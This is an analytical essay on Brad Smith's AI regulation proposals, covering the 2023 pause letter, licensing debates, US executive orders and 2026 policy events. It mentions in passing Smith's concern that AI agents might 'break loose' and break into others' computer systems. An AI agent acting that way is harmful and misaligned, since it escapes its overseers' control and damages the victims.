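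These two objections are in tension, since a rule that nobody can enforce shouldn't be able to shut anyone out. Both can be true if honest start-ups obey the law and criminals don't. But then the licence would also bind the leading American laboratories, which were building the most capable models and, with known addresses, investors and lawyers, could not easily ignore the law. Smith was largely concerned with preventing carelessness at one of those companies. A delay of a few years may also be worthwhile if people use it to fix vulnerable software or learn how to test models properly. Kapoor and Narayanan are more persuasive about the long run than about the first few years.

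Other critics doubted that licensing would suit the danger. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing. They found it hard to define safety standards that don't depend on what a model is used for, and they asked whether licensing protects established companies. Their main example is biological weapons. Researchers had warned that chatbots could help novices start a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. If such information is already easy to find, it might be better to control laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials. Their comparison used an early ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026, but it is still fair to ask where controls would do the most good.

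Carpenter (2024) considered a licence modelled on drug approval, in which a company must run required experiments before the government decides. He thought this approach fit AI poorly in several ways. It is hard to say what the product is, and some harms are so uncertain that nobody can put a probability on them. An AI developer would also be asking for approval of something that customers will use in ways the developer hasn't thought of, whereas a drug company tests a fixed compound for a stated disease.

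A commentary from Brookings, the Washington think tank, names both Smith and Altman and makes the opposite objection. It argues that licensing is insufficient on its own, especially if it covers only the largest models. This points to a drawback in Smith's best reply to Brennan, since a licence that covers fewer models burdens small companies less but leaves more harmful AI to other laws.

Part of the capture problem could be solved without giving up the licence. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single AI regulator might duplicate or contradict existing agencies. It favoured outside audits under government oversight and mandatory incident reports, because these let officials check companies' claims without a huge staff. An audit can't stop a release unless somebody has the power to act on it, so audits and licensing could work together. Smith wanted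 outside experts to test models, but he didn't say who would choose or pay them. If the developer does both, testers who want more work have a reason to be lenient.

The courts might also offer a newcomer some protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the government would have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model, because the Constitution requires fair procedure before the state takes such an interest away. A start-up could then have grounds to challenge an arbitrary decision, if it could afford the lawsuit. Microsoft could use the same procedures to fight any condition it disliked.

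## Smith's case against a pause and his forecast of US rules within a year

Brennan asked Smith about the pause letter and whether "we need to tap the brakes a bit here". Smith was not inclined to think so. He wanted the government to spend the next six months putting safeguards in place, and he expected some American regulation or legislation within a year.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

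The proposal was narrower than its title suggests, since companies could go on selling GPT-4 and doing most other AI research. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside experts would audit them. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". Governments would impose a moratorium only if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

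The signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and watermarks on synthetic content. Smith asked for much the same in the blueprint. He disagreed with them mainly about whether companies should keep training bigger models in the meantime.

### Smith's objections

Smith joked that the government would need 12 months just to debate a six-month pause. He was objecting to the signatories' fallback, a pause imposed by the government. They had first asked the companies themselves to pause, and very few companies could train the models the pause would cover. One of them was OpenAI, which depended on Microsoft's computers. Smith didn't say whether Microsoft would support a halt if OpenAI's competitors agreed to one, and Brennan didn't ask.

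Smith's joke about Congress was fair, but it also counts against his own plan. Congress would have to pass a law to require licences and create a new agency, as it probably would have for a compulsory pause. If it was too slow for a pause, it was likely to be too slow for a licence, and companies would keep training models without either. Smith also had a faster option in mind, an executive order, which a president can sign without Congress.

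Smith thought the more important question was what would have changed after six months. The signatories' answer was the shared protocols, which Smith didn't mention. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it believed that the leading companies would like to slow down but felt pressure to keep up with one another. If all of them publicly committed to stop, none would lose ground by spending the time on safety. A joint halt would therefore have changed the companies' incentives in a way that simply telling them to get on with the safeguards would not.

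The institute's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for doing the research safely. This is less encouraging about companies than about scientists, because most of the biologists worked at universities and had no product to sell, whereas Microsoft had just put GPT-4 into its search engine.

The institute also admitted that the government measures on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Laboratories would have resumed training before any new regulator existed, under protocols that no law enforced. The letter also called for systems built under the protocols to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and in 2023 nobody knew how to show that for a large language model. Smith was right that six months wouldn't have been enough to work that out, though it might have been enough to agree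 on a common set of tests.

Later events partly supported both sides. In July 2023, four months after the letter, Microsoft and other leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. Smith listed them that September in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The companies promised to look for safety risks in their most advanced models before release, share information about dangers with governments and each other, and guard against theft by insiders. Competitors could therefore agree on shared rules without stopping work. But the commitments did not require independent audits, which the letter's signatories had thought essential. The six months ended on 22 September without a joint halt, and the institute marked the date with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

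Smith also doubted that China would "jump on that bandwagon". The institute had answered this argument in March, saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That seems right for 2023. No Chinese company had released a model as strong as GPT-4, so a ban on going beyond GPT-4 would have restricted them little at first. Smith's objection becomes much stronger if the pause keeps being extended, and the signatories had asked for "at least" six months. They also wanted all key actors to take part, which raises the question of what happens if one refuses. China did restrain its companies in a different way in July 2023, when it issued rules requiring many providers of generative AI to pass a security assessment before offering it to the public.

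Smith said that slowing the technology would be extraordinarily difficult, and that it was better to "use six months to go faster" on safeguards. A company could slow training and speed up work on safeguards at the same time, since the people who write safety protocols are mostly not the people who train models. Smith's approach works only if safeguards catch up while training continues, but in October 2026 he told the BBC that AI was moving "faster than the speed of safety", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft's Brad Smith tells the BBC*.

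That doesn't prove the signatories right, because a pause in 2023 would have given regulators only six more months, and the gap Smith described was still there more than three years later. The better argument for the pause is that it would have given rival laboratories practice in stopping together, and a way to check that the others had stopped, before an emergency required it.

### The purchasing order

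Smith said he wanted an executive order under which the government would, in certain categories, buy AI services only from companies that follow safety protocols.

The protocols specified in the blueprint come from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The guide has four parts: *govern* (deciding who is responsible for risks), *map* (working out what a system is for and whom it could harm), *measure* (testing for those harms) and *manage* (choosing which risks to reduce and acting on them). It sets no minimum standard, so a company can follow every step and then decide that a large remaining risk is acceptable.

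Smith proposed starting with "critical decision systems", AI that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to essential resources or services. For example, if the Social Security Administration wanted software to help decide disability claims, it could buy the software only if the supplier signed a statement that it met a minimum level of the framework. A new office at NIST could set that level. The government would also draft standard contract terms and train purchasing staff to judge whether a product worked well and did not discriminate unlawfully.

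The supplier would vouch for itself, as the government already allowed for cybersecurity. Its statement would offer some assurance, because a company that knowingly lies to win a federal contract risks heavy penalties under the False Claims Act. But the statement would cover the company's procedures more than the safety of its product. It would also have required little extra from Microsoft, which had just promised the White House it would adopt the framework and already had internal rules that closely matched it.

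The order was a sensible proposal, but its bigger problem as an answer to the pause letter was that it addressed a different risk. The signatories were worried about the training of models stronger than GPT-4. Smith's rule would have applied to software, however simple, that helps decide who gets a benefit. It would not have covered a powerful new model until somebody tried to sell it to an agency for that kind of decision. The licence in his plan did address the signatories' worry, but it had to wait for Congress.

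### The forecast

Brennan asked whether "some regulation or some legislation" would happen in the year ahead, and Smith said he thought so. In the same CBS News broadcast, Krebs warned that a full legal framework would come slowly, which didn't really contradict Smith's forecast of only "some" rules.

Smith's forecast came true in about five months. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order required developers to tell the government if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to hand over the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, and by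 the end of January 2024 his administration was using it to compel reports.

These duties resemble the notice of training in Smith's licence, but they gave the government no power to refuse. The reporting threshold was also high. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a company could have trained a model with four times as much compute without reporting it, even though the signatories wanted everyone to stop well before that point.

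*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. Part of Smith's purchasing idea became government policy in March 2024, when the White House budget office told agencies to test and monitor any AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The Smith proposal's critical decision systems were much like the systems covered, but the policy made agencies responsible and did not require suppliers to attest to anything.

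Smith's forecast was correct as worded, but the wording was loose enough that one reporting duty satisfied it. By the end of May 2024 Congress had created neither a licence nor an agency. Smith had also hoped that the United States would at least keep pace with the rest of the world, but it did not. The European Union gave final approval to its AI Act, a binding law with duties for developers of powerful models, on 21 May 2024, a week before the year he had forecast ended.

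The American rules didn't last either. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House later reported to Congress. A further order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. Smith had recommended an executive order as a fast way to make rules, but the next president can revoke one alone. Smith had wanted legislation to follow, which would have been much harder to undo.

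### Licensing in Washington after 2023

For a few months legislation looked possible. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law that included licensing by an independent oversight body with the power to audit companies. Smith told their subcommittee on 12 September that the framework was "a strong and positive step" and that Microsoft supported licensing.

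His testimony mostly restates the blueprint, but it is more cautious in places. He wrote that a licence "may" require testing before release and notice of large training runs, and that Congress should think hard about the effect on open-source models. He also wanted countries with similar safety goals to accept each other's evaluations, so that a system judged safe in one could be used in another. He noted that airliners already work this way and can fly from Brussels to New York without being refitted on the way.

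Smith said Congress should replace Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from most claims over what their users post, with something better suited to AI. This is some evidence against Krebs's suspicion that the companies wanted protection from lawsuits, since a company interested only in legal protection would have had little reason to suggest it. However, Smith didn't say how much liability the replacement should impose.

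The framework never became law, and the politics changed. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its AI policy proposals. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* interprets them as a rejection of mandatory testing and safety standards. OpenAI preferred a voluntary arrangement, perhaps within a remodelled version of the government's AI Safety Institute. On 8 May 2025 Altman and Smith both testified before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing about winning the AI race. Altman had asked the Senate for AI licensing two years earlier. This time, the Washington Post reported, he told senators it would be disastrous for America's lead to require government approval before companies release powerful AI.

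In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let American and British government bodies test their most advanced models before deployment, as McCann (2026) reports in *The New Standard*. The testers would look for threats to national security and large-scale dangers to the public. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary review of new frontier models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order does not establish formal licensing or require advance clearance.

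Within weeks, though, the government acted as if it had a veto. Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* that officials believed Anthropic's model Fable 5 posed an urgent cybersecurity risk and, by Smith's account, asked the company to withdraw it. Anthropic refused. The Commerce Department then used export-control law, which governs what may go abroad, in a way that made the company pull Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, from the market everywhere, including the United States. Officials later pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. Fable 5 was back online by early July, and OpenAI scheduled the public launch of GPT-5.6 for 9 July.

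After this, Smith's joke about a government that needs a year to debate a pause seems less apt, because an administration that sees an urgent danger can stop a product in weeks. But it stopped only one company's finished models. The pause letter called for a halt to everyone's training runs, which is a much bigger step to take without a law.

### What Smith asked for in 2026

Smith defended the action against Anthropic but not how the government carried it out. In the July interview with Nolan, he said officials were right to act on what they knew, but their only tool was an export control. The result, he said, was "regulation without transparent or complete rules", which businesses couldn't plan around. He thought frontier models should be assessed before release, and he advised the government, "don't be heavy-handed". He also had a commercial reason to care, since politicians in Europe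 and Canada had taken the episode as a warning against relying on American technology, and he said foreign customers wouldn't buy unless they were sure of supply.

By October he was asking for more. He told the BBC that a washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI, and that every carton of milk is subject to safety rules and inspection. Constantin lists three measures he proposed:

- an emergency brake for AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices, which is wider than the brake in the blueprint;
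- a legal duty to report incidents, so that if AI agents "break loose" and get into somebody's computer systems, the victim finds out;
- evaluation of frontier models by government experts, who might have to sign off on them before release.

The duty to tell victims is the newest of these. California's AI safety law already requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state, but those reports don't help a company that hasn't noticed the break-in. Smith called voluntary pledges to the White House a good step but no longer enough. Two days after the BBC released the interview, he told reporters in Dublin that AI needed "real and effective safety standards", according to *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026), an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle.

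Smith considered the evaluation of models the most important measure. It is also the closest he came in these interviews to his earlier idea of licensing, because a company that can't release a model until an official signs off effectively needs a licence. But Constantin presents sign-off as a question Smith raised, and Smith spoke of thinking about how to apply the inspections used for other products to AI. He named Britain as the country best placed to lead, because he considers its AI Security Institute the best in the world at testing models.

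Smith supported a licence and a new American agency in September 2023, but it is unclear whether he still does. In the 2026 interviews, as Nolan and Constantin report them, he doesn't repeat or withdraw either proposal. Neither proposal appears in the titles of the posts listed on Microsoft's *Responsible AI* page between November 2025 and October 2026, but this is only weak evidence that the company has dropped them.

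Congress has come back to the idea. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Smith described on television because it would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to outsiders. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is closer to the pause letter than to anything Smith has proposed. Most of its measures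 would take 18 months to start, while Smith thought the government would be too slow to arrange a six-month pause.
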